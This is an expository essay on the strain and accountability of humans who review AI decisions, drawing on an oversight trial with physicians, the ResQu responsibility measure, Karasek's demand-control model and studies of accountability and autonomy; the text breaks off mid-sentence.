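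In management, the AI did part of a manager's work, such as assigning shifts or recommending job candidates, and everyone came to expect its output to be followed. Workers could depart from it, but that was harder than going along with it. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made a recommendation, choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending".

Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for when workers remain accountable for outcomes that the AI now partly or wholly decides. The asymmetry was clearest among the bank staff. However, they are not quite reviewers, because nobody had asked them to check the software's decisions. Their accountability is also milder, since explaining a refusal to an angry customer is less serious than facing a lawsuit. The recruiting director's position is closer to the caseworker's, because both have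 the authority to disagree but have to justify their decision only when they do.

Sixteen interviews can show that such jobs exist and how they feel to the people in them, but not how common they are. The sample also covers each of the software's roles in only one industry, so it can't show whether the bankers' difficulties came from the software's role or from banking. The researchers did not interview customers or the employers who set up these arrangements.

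### When the system fails unnoticed

A loan officer who cannot change a refusal at least knows that she can't. Missing information is more dangerous because a reviewer may not realise that she lacks it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026.

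Researchers asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. They told the physicians that the AI had scored 96% in validation tests, but they had edited its advice to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and the image on the screen also came from different recordings, as a further clue that something was badly wrong.

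The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of the recordings were normal, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned without being asked that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18.

A common proposal for preventing this is to make reviewers form their own opinion first. Half of the physicians classified each sound before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise their answer. This did not help: they scored 52% in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Yet their initial answers were not significantly less accurate at the end of the experiment than at the start. They could do the task, but gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed.

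Part of the explanation may be automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of checking it oneself. The physicians also seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that answered first, physicians lost confidence in their initial answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI, even though those answers did not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues present this interpretation as tentative.

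Even in the first block, when the AI was good, the physicians' 81% was below the 90% that the AI would have scored alone. In the later blocks, the physicians did better than the failing AI, so a hospital that added a physician as a safety net would have gained something. But the AI made the physicians' results worse in those blocks, so the hospital would have done better still by switching it off.

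The trial isolates the effect of information fairly well. The physicians could enter any answer and replay each recording as often as they wanted, so they had authority and time. But 18 of the 48 were final-year medical students, and nobody had a patient to examine. A real system would also be unlikely to go from 90% to zero within 40 cases. This sudden decline should have been easier to notice than a gradual one, although the physicians had few cases in which to notice it.

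The physicians had an error rate to go by, but it was no longer accurate, which is hard to discover when seeing one case at a time. Schlicker and colleagues note that hospitals and developers can track results over many patients and may be better able to detect a malfunction. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which developers or others look for patterns over days or weeks and can retrain the system. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. A physician would be in this position if she were blamed for missing a system-wide decline that nobody had given her the means to see.

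AI agents, which take long series of actions on their own, make real-time oversight even harder. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses as its main example a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She loses the benefit of the agent if she approves every action, but if she only looks at overall patterns, she may find out too late about harm that built up over many small steps.

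Baum and colleagues propose that a reviewer exercise much of her control in advance, by setting limits and specifying when the agent must stop and ask. She would then inspect the results and improve the rules. Their argument is philosophical, and they have not tested whether people can write such rules well. They also think she should have to answer for the results even if she is not at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. That may be fair to a person who wrote the rules, but much less fair to an employee who inherited them.

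### Measuring a reviewer's influence

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a way to calculate how much a reviewer changes outcomes, which checks of authority, time and information do not show. They were concerned that a person may bear full legal responsibility while contributing very little, and they cited Elish's moral crumple zones as an example.

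Their measure uses entropy, which in information theory is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome. A decision that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit, and a decision that is certain has an entropy of 0. For a system that makes a recommendation to a person who then decides, the formula is:

Responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Y is the system's recommendation and Z is the final decision. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the final decision before anyone knows the recommendation. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward, which in this model can come only from the person. The result ranges from 0, when the recommendation fully determines the decision, to 1, when the decision is independent of it.

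Suppose that half of the recommendations in the benefits office are to pay and half are to refuse, and that the caseworker reverses 2% of them at random. On 120 files, that is two or three a day. Her reversals affect both kinds equally, so the final decisions are also evenly split and H(Z) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, there is a 98% chance that the decision will match it and a 2% chance that it will not:

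H(Z | Y) = −0.98 × log₂(0.98) − 0.02 × log₂(0.02) ≈ 0.14 bits

About 14% of the uncertainty in outcomes therefore comes from her, though this does not mean she determined 14% of the decisions. The figure is much higher than 2% because entropy measures unpredictability, and rare reversals are hard to predict.

It also doesn't mean that her decisions were good, because the formula doesn't take the correct answers into account. If all her reversals corrected mistakes, again divided equally between payments and refusals, she would still score 14%. If she ignored the files and tossed a coin for each one, she would score 100%. She would score 0 if she studied every file carefully and agreed with the system each time, or if she reversed every recommendation, because in both cases anyone who knew the recommendation could predict the outcome.

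The mix of cases also affects her share. If 90% of the recommendations were to pay and she still reversed 2% at random, her share would be about 27%, even though her behavior had not changed. The measure is therefore useful for detecting a reviewer with almost no influence, but a poor target for managers to set. It also assumes that the person and the system behave consistently over time, and it omits how long a decision takes, which is often the main constraint in review work.

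Douer and Meyer's theoretical results show why formal authority may give a reviewer little control. They modelled a weapon system whose operator has the final word on every target, knows how good the automation is and makes the best use of all the information. When the automation was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share in determining the outcome fell below 20%. She could overrule the automation at any time but rarely had a good reason to. Her share was higher when she and the system's designers disagreed strongly about which errors were worse, because that gave her a reason to depart from its advice.

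### How responsible people feel

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared this theory with what people do and feel. They asked 60 students to play quality inspectors who accepted or rejected items by the length of a rectangle on a screen. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. Each student worked with two classification systems, a weak one that was right 69% of the time and a strong one that was right 87%. The rectangles were easy to tell apart for half of the students and hard for the others.

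The students then rated from 1 to 7 how much they had relied on the system and whether they could have done as well without it. The researchers combined these answers into a score for felt responsibility.

| Student's task | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
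| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Most of the predictions were roughly right. The exception was students with the hard task and the strong system, who should have left nearly everything to the system but contributed 46% of the uncertainty. They would have done better by following its advice. More human influence made the results worse, as it did with the physicians in the first block of the heart-sound trial.

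In a second experiment, 30 more students did the hard task with two strong systems, one of which raised far more false alarms. With the ordinary system, their measured share was 43% and their felt responsibility was 2.3. With the system that raised more false alarms, these rose to 85% and 4.2. Across the six combinations of task and system in the two experiments, average measured share and average felt responsibility had a correlation of 0.94, so the students had a good sense of when they were contributing little. In a different setting, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less causally linked to a drone crash.

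But the 2019 score measures how much the students thought they had contributed, not whether they expected to answer for the result. They were judging rectangles for small rewards and faced no risk of being sued. A separate question, closer to accountability, was whether a human aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Students with the hard task and the strong system gave this an average of 4.3 out of 7, although they had rated their own contribution at only 2.5. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, but the answers suggest that people can know they have little influence over a decision and still think that a human is responsible for it.

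## What does the demand-control model predict for review jobs?

A reviewer who knows she has little influence over decisions, but expects to answer for them, may well find the work stressful. The demand-control model, one of the most influential theories of stress at work, relates strain to the demands of a job and the worker's freedom to decide how to meet them. It predicts strain for a reviewer with a long queue and little say over it. But the model does not include accountability, and most later research contradicts the popular idea that control protects people from the effects of heavy demands.

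### Demands and decision latitude

Robert Karasek developed the demand-control model to join two lines of research. One linked pressure to illness but rarely considered how much freedom workers had, while the other linked freedom and skill to job satisfaction but rarely considered workload. An earlier American survey had shown that executives and assembly-line workers could both have stressful jobs, but it left unexplained why the two groups differed in satisfaction. In *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, Karasek (1979) thought the difference was probably due to how much freedom each group had.

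In his model, demands are the psychological pressures of getting the work done, not the physical effort. His American data came from a survey that asked whether people had to work fast or hard, whether they had too much to do or too little time, and whether they faced conflicting demands.

Decision latitude is a worker's "potential control over his tasks and his conduct during the working day". It combines decision authority, which covers freedom in how to work and a say over what happens, with skill discretion, which covers whether the work takes skill and creativity and offers variety and new things to learn. Karasek added the two together because people who had one usually had the other. He noted that lumber graders were an exception, since they did skilled work with little authority to decide. Graders judge the quality of timber that other people have cut, so their job loosely resembles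 a reviewer's.

Karasek also proposed that demands put a person into an energised state, and that latitude lets her turn that energy into action, for instance by solving the problem or reordering her tasks. If she can do nothing, the energy stays with her as mental strain. He admitted that his data could only suggest this process.

### Four types of job

Rating jobs as high or low on demands and on control gives four types. The ordinary occupations in this table come from *Demand/Control Model* (2011) in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, which places them by their average scores in the United States.

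| | Low demands | High demands |
|---|---|---|
| Low latitude | Passive: billing clerks, janitors; a monitor waiting for rare alarms | High-strain: assemblers, waiters, inspectors; the caseworker with a full queue |
| High latitude | Low-strain: repairmen, natural scientists | Active: physicians, judges, engineers |

Karasek expected the most strain in high-strain jobs. Active jobs are just as demanding, but people in them can act on a problem and learn from it, so the model predicts only average strain. For passive jobs, it predicts a gradual loss of skill and initiative.

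The benefits caseworker has a high-strain job. Careful checking puts her behind schedule, the work is repetitive, and she cannot change her quota. If the office cut the quota from 120 files a day to 30 and changed nothing else, she would have 16 minutes for each file, but the job would become passive rather than low-strain.

A survey might still miss her lack of latitude. One standard question is whether the job allows a worker to make a lot of decisions, and she makes 120 a day. The ILO Encyclopaedia says the model fails for top executives for a similar reason, since making decisions is their main demand. Decisions are the reviewer's workload too, so making more of them won't relieve her strain unless she can also choose how to do the checking and her conclusions influence the outcome.

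Decision latitude also covers only part of the control a reviewer needs. It includes authority, but the model counts lack of time as a demand, and Karasek's scale had no question about information, though he listed "decision resources" among the things future research should measure separately. The physicians in the heart-sound trial had considerable latitude over the task but mostly still missed the AI's failure.

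The monitor fits the passive type. On a quiet shift she has no reason to work fast and little to decide or learn. The model predicts that her skills will decline, which resembles Elish's account of pilots whose skills decay while the autopilot flies. The fit is imperfect, because staying alert for hours takes an effort that questions about speed and workload don't measure. Her job also becomes very demanding within seconds when an alarm goes off, and by then she may be out of practice.

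Later researchers added a third dimension, social support from colleagues and supervisors. In this version the worst jobs combine high demands, low control and isolation, which is called "iso-strain". Reviewers who work through a queue alone could fall into this group, and Wagner also lists lack of support as a sign of a rubber stamp. The ILO Encyclopaedia reports that iso-strain has predicted chronic disease in several studies, although the results for support are less consistent than for control.

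### What Karasek found

Karasek tested the model on national surveys of working men. The American survey covered about 950 men in 1972, and the Swedish one interviewed 1,926 men in both 1968 and 1974. He left women out because housework adds demands of its own. Demands and latitude were only weakly correlated, at 0.11 in the American data and 0.25 in the Swedish, so many men had demanding jobs without the freedom one might expect to come with them.

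He used these data to estimate how common severe symptoms were in the 10% of jobs with the most strain and the 10% with the least.

| Symptom | Country | Most strain | Least strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | United States | 43% | 17% |
| Depression | Sweden | 30% | 11% |
| Exhaustion | United States | 34% | 11% |
| Exhaustion | Sweden | 49% | 20% |

The two countries used different questions, so the levels are not comparable, but the gaps are large in both. Swedes in high-strain jobs also used more sleeping pills and tranquillisers and, according to national insurance records, took more sick leave. Unhappy workers may describe their jobs too gloomily, so Karasek replaced the Swedes' own descriptions of how skilled their work was with ratings by government experts, and the results were about the same. He had no such check for their descriptions of job demands.

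The repeated interviews also helped address the possibility that people prone to depression might end up in worse jobs. Symptoms generally became more common as the Swedish men grew older, but they became less common among men whose job strain had fallen. This is better evidence that job strain causes symptoms than a single survey could provide, though something else in a man's life could have changed both his job and his health.

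The men in passive jobs were often dissatisfied, but they did not have markedly more symptoms of mental strain. This suggests that the monitor will be bored and discontented more than exhausted.

Karasek also rejected the idea that having too many decisions wears people down. More latitude went with fewer symptoms at every level of demands, and he concluded that constraints on decisions were the main problem. He therefore hoped that employers could reduce strain without cutting output by giving workers more say.

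### Two hypotheses that are easy to confuse

That hope can rest on either of two claims. On the additive hypothesis, demands increase strain and control reduces it, and the two effects simply add up:

Strain = a + b × Demands − c × Control

On the buffering hypothesis, control also weakens the harm that demands do. This needs an extra term, called an interaction, in which the two variables are multiplied:

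Strain = a + b × Demands − c × Control − d × (Demands × Control)

All the coefficients apart from a, the starting level, are positive. In the first equation, one more point of demands adds b points of strain for everyone. In the second, it adds b − d × Control points, which is less for people with more control. Both equations predict that the high-strain job has the most strain of the four, so finding that people in such jobs are worst off is not evidence for buffering.

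A German study shows what a purely additive pattern looks like. Burr, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand–Control Model as a Predictor of Depressive Symptoms*, followed 2,212 employees for about five years and then counted how many had depressive symptoms above a standard threshold. The share was 6% in low-strain jobs, 9% in active jobs, 11% in passive jobs and 14% in high-strain jobs. If high demands and high control each count as 1 and low ones as 0, a simple equation reproduces all four figures:

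Share with symptoms = 11 + 3 × Demands − 5 × Control

High demands added three percentage points whether control was high or low. If control had buffered demands, the increase from passive to high-strain jobs would have been larger than the increase from low-strain to active jobs. The result held after Burr and colleagues adjusted for earlier symptoms, age, gender and social position, although the study was too small to rule out a modest interaction.

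Karasek's position was less clear than later summaries suggest. He called his model an interaction, but the version he preferred defined strain as the excess of demands over latitude. That is the additive equation with b and c equal, and he acknowledged that such a formula is often impossible to distinguish from an additive one. When he tested for an interaction beyond that, he found "only moderate evidence" for mental strain and clearer evidence for dissatisfaction. Much of his theory therefore still holds if latitude does not buffer the effect of demands on strain.

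### Does control buffer demands?

*Ten years on* (Häusser, Mojzisch and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 83 studies published between 1998 and 2007. Studies with enough participants almost always supported the additive hypothesis for general psychological well-being. For well-being at work, support was weaker in studies that followed people over time, so part of the association may run the other way. People who are already unhappy may come to see their jobs as more demanding. The evidence for buffering was very weak overall.

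Most studies are too small to detect a weak interaction between job demands and job control, so failing to find one does not show that there is none. *Quantifying the Evidence for the Absence of the Job Demands and Job Control Interaction* (Huth and Chung-Yan, 2023) therefore used Bayesian statistics, which can weigh the evidence for no effect against the evidence for some effect. It combined 104 published effect sizes with 14 data sets of individual workers' answers and found strong evidence that the interaction is absent. The conclusion held in separate analyses of long-term studies and of curved relationships.

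Gonzalez-Mulé, Kim and Ryu (2021), in *A Meta-analytic Test of Multiplicative and Additive Models of Job Demands, Resources, and Stress*, reached much the same conclusion from 77 samples with more than 141,000 people. Demands and control each had a weak to moderate relationship with strain, but their interaction hardly mattered in almost all cases. The ILO Encyclopaedia defends the model by arguing that a multiplied term is too strict a test for most sample sizes. That argument is fair for a single study of a few hundred workers, but much weaker against results on this scale.

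Some large studies do find buffering. *In search of the 'buffering' effect in the job demands–control model* (Zou, Zhou and Williams, 2022) analysed a 2011 survey of more than 19,000 British employees. It scored demands from 1 to 5, control from 1 to 4, and psychological well-being from 1 to 5. Its coefficients imply that one extra point of demands lowered well-being by 0.43 points for employees with the least control and by 0.30 points for those with the most. Moving from the least control to the most therefore removed about 30% of the harm, but most people differ in control by much less than that. The survey also measured everything at one point in time, so it cannot show whether the job conditions or the level of well-being came first.

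Erik Gonzalez-Mulé, who led the 2021 meta-analysis, has also published contrary results on mortality. *Job stressors more likely to cause declines in mental health and death* (Dolan, 2020) describes a study in which Gonzalez-Mulé and Bethany Cockburn used data on 3,148 Americans, 211 of whom died over 20 years. Among people with little control, high demands were associated with poorer mental health, which was associated with a higher risk of death. An earlier study of his also linked high demands to more deaths when control was low and fewer when it was high.

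These findings concern death rather than strain, so they do not directly contradict his meta-analysis. They rest on few deaths once the sample is split by demands and control, and Gonzalez-Mulé called the results for physical health mixed and inconclusive. A larger study of heart disease and stroke conflicts with these findings. *Job Strain, Job Insecurity, and Incident Cardiovascular Disease in the Women’s Health Study* followed 22,086 women for ten years. Women in high-strain jobs were 38% more likely than those in low-strain jobs to have a heart attack, stroke or similar event. The figure was the same for women in active jobs, so control gave no visible protection to women whose jobs were demanding.

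Poor measurement may hide some of control's buffering effect. *Psychosocial work environment beyond WEIRD* (2025) pooled 21 studies of the model's main questionnaire and put its reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.74 for control and 0.60 for demands. Tests for buffering multiply the two scores to form an interaction term. If the scales are unrelated, that term's reliability is the product of theirs, about 0.44, so a real effect would appear less than half its true size.

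Another possibility is that control helps only when it bears on the particular demand. Häusser and colleagues call this the matching principle, and it fitted the results in their review. The British survey asked about time pressure and about control over the pace, order and hours of work, which match fairly well. *The Demand-Control Model*, a survey of 2,485 workers in five sectors including health care and banking, likewise found interactions only in specific occupational groups. Freedom to set aside a difficult file might help the caseworker with her queue, but freedom to rearrange her desk would not. This is an extrapolation, since the studies did not test reviewers. The matching principle could also be a convenient explanation for why a theory works in some data sets and not in others.

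### What the additive version supports

Even without buffering, the model predicts that the caseworker will on average be worse off than someone with the same workload and more say, or someone with the same say and a lighter workload. The evidence that low control matters in its own right is fairly broad. *Psychosocial work stressors and risk of all-cause and coronary heart disease mortality* (Taouk, Spittal and colleagues) reviewed 32 studies and found higher death rates among workers with low control. In the German study, 13% of employees with low decision authority had depressive symptoms at the end, compared with 8% of those with more. After adjustment, the risk was still about 30% higher, although the range of uncertainty nearly included no increase.

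Employers should therefore give reviewers more control before they become overloaded, because the benefit does not depend on high demands. Even reviewers with plenty of control may not cope with a high quota. The type of demand matters too. Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues found that hindrances, such as red tape, were more strongly linked with strain than challenges were. Twelve minutes of paperwork for correcting a machine's mistake looks like a hindrance.

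The model predicts average differences between jobs, and these differences are moderate. In the German study, 86% of people in high-strain jobs did not reach the threshold for depressive symptoms. Most of this research measured depression, exhaustion or general well-being, and exhaustion is only one part of burnout. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, results are somewhat less robust in studies of single white-collar occupations, which include many review jobs.

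### Where accountability would fit

A caseworker who could lose her job over a mistake may have the same scores for demands and latitude as one who will never have to explain her decisions. The model therefore can't predict anything about accountability without some addition.

The simplest option is to treat accountability as one more demand. Karasek's scale already includes conflicting demands, and a reviewer who will be in trouble both for missing errors and for missing her quota would presumably report them. Karasek also thought that fear of unemployment might affect the scores. On this reading, accountability and low control each add some strain, and having both adds no more than the sum of the two.

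The alternative is to give accountability its own place in the equation:

Strain = a + b × Demands − c × Control + e × Accountability − f × (Accountability × Control)

If f in the last term is positive, accountability does the most harm to people with the least control over the outcome. The large meta-analyses do not settle whether it is positive, because they tested whether control buffers demands in general, and most demands in these surveys are about workload. The matching principle gives a slight reason to expect a positive f, since the authority to change a decision bears directly on what a reviewer must answer for. Estimating f requires studies that measure accountability and autonomy in the same people.

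Karasek warned that "responsibility" mixes demands with latitude, because people with responsible jobs usually have both. Researchers who only asked workers how much responsibility they have might find that those with more are doing well and credit the responsibility, when it was the latitude that helped. In a review job, the employer can give workers responsibility without latitude.

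## Does accountability without control cause strain?

The closest direct test is a pair of studies published in 2006 by Angela Hall, a management researcher, and several colleagues, who asked workers how accountable they felt and how much autonomy their jobs gave them. In the first study, people who felt more accountable reported more job tension and less job satisfaction, unless they had plenty of autonomy. The second study found the same pattern for job satisfaction and for emotional exhaustion, the main component of burnout. In *An accountability account*, a 2015 review of later research, Hall, Frink and Buckley write that autonomy "neutralized the dysfunctional effects" of accountability.

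In the equation with a separate term for accountability, this result means that f is positive. Each extra point of accountability adds e − f × Control points of strain, which was about zero for workers with a lot of autonomy.

Neither study was about people who check automated decisions. Like decision latitude, job autonomy also leaves out the information that a reviewer needs.

### Who finds accountability stressful

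These studies measure felt accountability, which is how much people expect to have to answer for their decisions. To feel accountable, people must have an audience in mind and believe that rewards or penalties depend on its judgment. They can feel this way even if nobody ever evaluates them, as when a caseworker worries for years about an audit that never happens.

Accountability does not upset everyone. Hall and colleagues found that most studies link it with more job tension, but some link it with higher job satisfaction and others with lower. They suggest that people may need some accountability to stay motivated and suffer only when there is too much. *Accountability at Work*, a December 2025 study of Dutch healthcare staff, still described the effect of accountability on front-line professionals as unclear.

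Whether accountability causes strain seems to depend partly on a person's other resources, such as their reputation. In *The Moderating Effects of Personal Reputation on Accountability–Strain Relationships* (2009), Laird, Perryman and colleagues surveyed 470 full-time workers, including plumbers, car salespeople and business owners. They measured accountability and reputation first, then tension, mood and satisfaction about six weeks later. Among people who thought they had a strong reputation at work, those who felt more accountable were less tense, less depressed at work and more satisfied. Among people who thought their reputation was weak, those who felt more accountable did worse on all three measures.

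A good reputation may bring a worker some control. Laird and colleagues argue that employers monitor well-regarded people less, leave more decisions to them and give them the benefit of the doubt when something goes wrong. A reviewer whose manager knows her mainly by her error counts would have little of this protection.

Research on people who must answer for what others do comes a little closer to review work. Zellars, Hochwarter and colleagues (2011), in *Accountability for others, perceived resources, and well being*, surveyed two samples, of 201 and 182 people. Among those who felt short of resources, people with more accountability for others reported more tension and less satisfaction. Among those with ample resources the relationship was curved, so more accountability was not always worse. The "others" in this study were people, though, and a supervisor can talk to, train or warn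 a subordinate, which a reviewer can rarely do with software.

The effect of accountability also depends on how well a person fits the job. Lanivich, Brees and colleagues (2010) found that people who felt well suited to their work were more satisfied and less depressed when they were highly accountable. So an employer cannot assume that accountability will wear down every reviewer in the same job.

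### Responsibility for costly mistakes on the shop floor

Factory workers who operated computer-controlled machine tools had a job rather like reviewing. They spent much of the shift watching a machine work and stepped in when it went wrong. Martin and Wall (1989), in *Double machine operation and psychological strain*, followed operators of computer-controlled drilling machines as they rotated between running one machine, running two, and running two with high responsibility for the products.

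| | Low responsibility for products | High responsibility for products |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | Starting point | Not tested |
| Two machines | No effect on strain | More strain |

Adding a second machine did not by itself increase the operators' strain. Strain rose only when they also had more responsibility for what the machines produced. Workload alone may therefore not show how much strain a review job causes, since two reviewers with the same number of files may have very different amounts to lose from a mistake.

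Martin and Wall had no operators with one machine and high responsibility, so they could not tell whether responsibility is stressful in any job or only when attention is already stretched. Their result shows that responsibility can add to strain in automated work, but because they did not vary control, it does not show that control would have prevented that strain.

The same group of researchers did treat control and responsibility as separate things. Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990), in *Advanced manufacturing technology and work design*, built a theory of automated shop-floor work around control, cognitive demand, production responsibility and social contact. Jackson, Wall and colleagues (1993), in *New measures of job control, cognitive demand, and production responsibility*, then wrote questions to measure five characteristics of a job:

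- control over timing
- control over methods
- the demand to monitor
- the demand to solve problems
- responsibility for production

The answers from two samples of shop-floor employees fitted a model with five distinct factors. This addresses much of Karasek's objection that "responsibility" mixes demands with latitude. A researcher could also separately measure how closely reviewers must watch a system, how serious their mistakes are and how much say they have.

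### Better performance and more exhaustion

Employers have a reason to hold people accountable even if it tires them. In *Dancing in Shackles*, Li, Liu and Yu (2022) surveyed office workers in China three times, two weeks apart. The first round measured felt accountability with statements such as "I often have to explain why I do certain things at work". The second measured work overload and "obsessive passion", a drive to work that people feel unable to control. The third measured emotional exhaustion and performance. The final sample included 294 of the 382 people who gave valid answers in the first round.

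People who felt more accountable rated their own performance higher and were more exhausted, but both correlations were weak (0.15 for performance and 0.22 for exhaustion). Differences in felt accountability accounted for only about 5% of the variation in exhaustion. Felt accountability correlated more strongly with overload (0.44), which in turn correlated with exhaustion (0.46).

Li and colleagues conclude that accountability exhausts people partly by making them feel overloaded. In their standardised model, one step up in accountability goes with 0.547 of a step in overload, and one step in overload goes with 0.363 of a step in exhaustion. The indirect effect is the product:

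0.547 × 0.363 ≈ 0.199

The article's text gives this effect as −0.220, which would mean that accountability reduced exhaustion through overload. Its results table gives +0.199, which matches the multiplication, so the minus sign is almost certainly a mistake.

This route to exhaustion makes sense for the caseworker. If she expects to answer for her decisions, she may reread a file, add a note to protect herself and worry about the last case during the next one. Each file then tires her more, even though the queue is no longer than before. On this account, accountability is one more demand, which is the simpler of the two ways to fit it into Karasek's model.

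Unexpectedly, people with more obsessive passion were less exhausted, and obsessive passion was also more common among the highly accountable. Li and colleagues think the effort these people put in may ease their worry about the future in a very competitive job market. Accountability seems to have raised exhaustion in some ways and lowered it in others, which may help explain why its overall correlation with exhaustion is so small.

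The theory behind the study is that accountability wears people out by making them feel controlled. But Li and colleagues did not measure autonomy, so they could not test this explanation or whether autonomy protects people, as Hall found.

### Responsibility that exceeds authority

The leading theory of burnout also holds that people suffer when they must answer for more than they can control. In *Job Burnout*, Maslach, Schaufeli and Leiter (2001) trace burnout to lasting mismatches between a person and a job in six areas: workload, control, reward, community, fairness and values. A mismatch in control can mean that someone lacks the authority or resources to do the work well. One form is responsibility that exceeds authority, which Maslach and colleagues expect to distress people who care about results they have no means of delivering.

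That describes the caseworker well if she cares whether claimants get the right decision. She may also have a workload mismatch because of her quota, and a fairness mismatch if she takes the blame for errors built into the system.

The theory has some support, though less on this point than on others. The review *Burnout in nursing* found that studies typically supported the six areas as predictors of burnout, but 31 studies covered workload and only 10 covered job control and reward. Studies of control also do not necessarily compare it with how much a nurse must answer for. Data on a nurse with little control and little responsibility would be evidence about control in general, but not about responsibility that exceeds authority.

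The theory also overlaps with the demand-control model. Its first two areas, workload and control, reflect that model, according to *A factor confirmation and convergent validity of the “areas of worklife scale”*, which tested a Spanish version of the theory's questionnaire. So when both theories predict trouble for the caseworker, their predictions rest largely on the same idea.

### Why autonomy might matter more here than for workload

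Hall's result seems to conflict with the large meta-analyses, including the Bayesian one that found strong evidence against an interaction between demands and control. The matching principle offers one way to reconcile them, because accountability differs from workload. A caseworker who can take her 120 files in any order still has to get through all of them, but if she can change a wrong decision, she can correct the error she would be blamed for.

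Control could also increase the strain of accountability, because a person with full authority has no excuse when something goes wrong. Observers in the blame experiments did consider whether a driver had some means of stepping in. Hall's workers did not show this pattern, but they may have been able to use their autonomy to avoid mistakes. A reviewer with authority but no information would lose her excuse without becoming better able to avoid mistakes.

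The less flattering explanation is that small studies produce misleading interactions. Suppose that the true interaction is tiny, worth 0.05 on a standardised scale on which 0 means no effect. In a sample of 200, about the size of each of Zellars and colleagues' samples, chance typically shifts the estimate by about 0.07 either way:

1 / √200 ≈ 0.07

By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant only if it is about twice that far from zero, or 0.14. Such a study would detect the true effect only about 11% of the time, and when it did, its estimate would be nearly three times too large or more. If journals prefer significant results, readers will mostly see the exaggerated ones.

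Hall's team at least found the pattern twice. If there were no interaction, two independent studies would both give a significant result in the predicted direction about once in 1,600 attempts (0.025 × 0.025). That is reassuring only if researchers publish every attempt and test few interactions, and researchers in this field test a great many. Hall, Frink and Buckley observe that accountability research has "overwhelmingly" looked for interactions with some other variable, such as negative moods, political skill, reputation, resources, fit or autonomy. Wayne Hochwarter and Gerald Ferris co-wrote the 2006 studies and those on reputation, accountability for others and fit, so these findings are less independent than they may appear.

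Both explanations may be partly right. Autonomy plausibly reduces the harm from accountability somewhat, but it may not remove that harm as completely as the word "neutralized" implies.

### Does strain make people feel accountable?

Most of this evidence comes from people describing both their jobs and their feelings. Someone in a bad mood may rate everything about her work more harshly, which would produce a correlation between accountability and exhaustion even if neither affected the other. Li and colleagues tested for this and found no serious problem, but their test detects only a bias strong enough to dominate all the answers. Their measure of performance is also weak, because people rated their own work.

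A general bad mood less easily explains Hall's finding that the correlation between accountability and tension differed with autonomy. If gloomy people exaggerate both their accountability and their tension, they should do so whether they have much autonomy or little, and the correlation would appear in both groups.

Strain may also lead reviewers to report more accountability. An exhausted reviewer makes more mistakes, so her manager asks more questions, and she accurately reports that she often has to explain herself. She might also take a question as an accusation when a rested colleague would not.

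Li and colleagues asked about accountability first and measured exhaustion only in the last round, a few weeks later. Laird and colleagues likewise measured tension and mood only in their second survey. The exhausted workers may have been just as exhausted at the start, so the delay does not show that accountability came before the strain. To find out, researchers would have to measure strain in every round and see whether it rises after accountability does.

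A few experiments avoid this problem. Martin and Wall compared the same operators under different arrangements, so the kind of person who ends up in a responsible job cannot explain the difference. Hall and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates in which accountability for outcomes increased the stress of making a decision. A reviewer is in that position when managers judge them by whether a decision turned out wrong. These experiments give fairly good reason to think that accountability itself can cause strain. The evidence that autonomy protects people from that strain still comes from surveys.

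### Do reviewers feel the accountability they have?

Reviewers who are accountable on paper may not feel accountable, though the argument so far has assumed that they do. Laird and colleagues point out that people in similar jobs, with comparable demands, often report very different levels of accountability.

*Don't blame me* describes a drone experiment that gives some idea of when people stop feeling responsible. The researchers recruited 280 people online to oversee an autonomous delivery drone through ten short flights, and analysed results from 274 participants. Each flight ended in an emergency such as a failed camera, strong wind or an obstacle. Participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI could grey out actions as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one to select.

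In the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never removed it. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how much they agreed that they were responsible for that crash.

People who could select only one action felt clearly less responsible than everyone else. Among the others, having two, four or six actions to choose from made no significant difference.

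The overseers who had a choice felt more responsible for a crash they could not have prevented. Presumably they didn't know that the other actions would have failed too. People may therefore detach when they can see that they have no control, but still feel responsible when the lack of control is hidden from them. Most reviewers can at least approve or override, so they are probably more like the participants with two actions than those with one. An override button may be enough to make the caseworker feel responsible for errors she could not have spotted.

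### Detachment instead of distress

Losing responsibility did not make the drone job better in every way. In a companion paper on the same experiment, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, reported how much autonomy participants felt they had and how meaningful they found the task. They asked several times during the session. Their published coefficients imply these averages, on a scale from 1 to 7:

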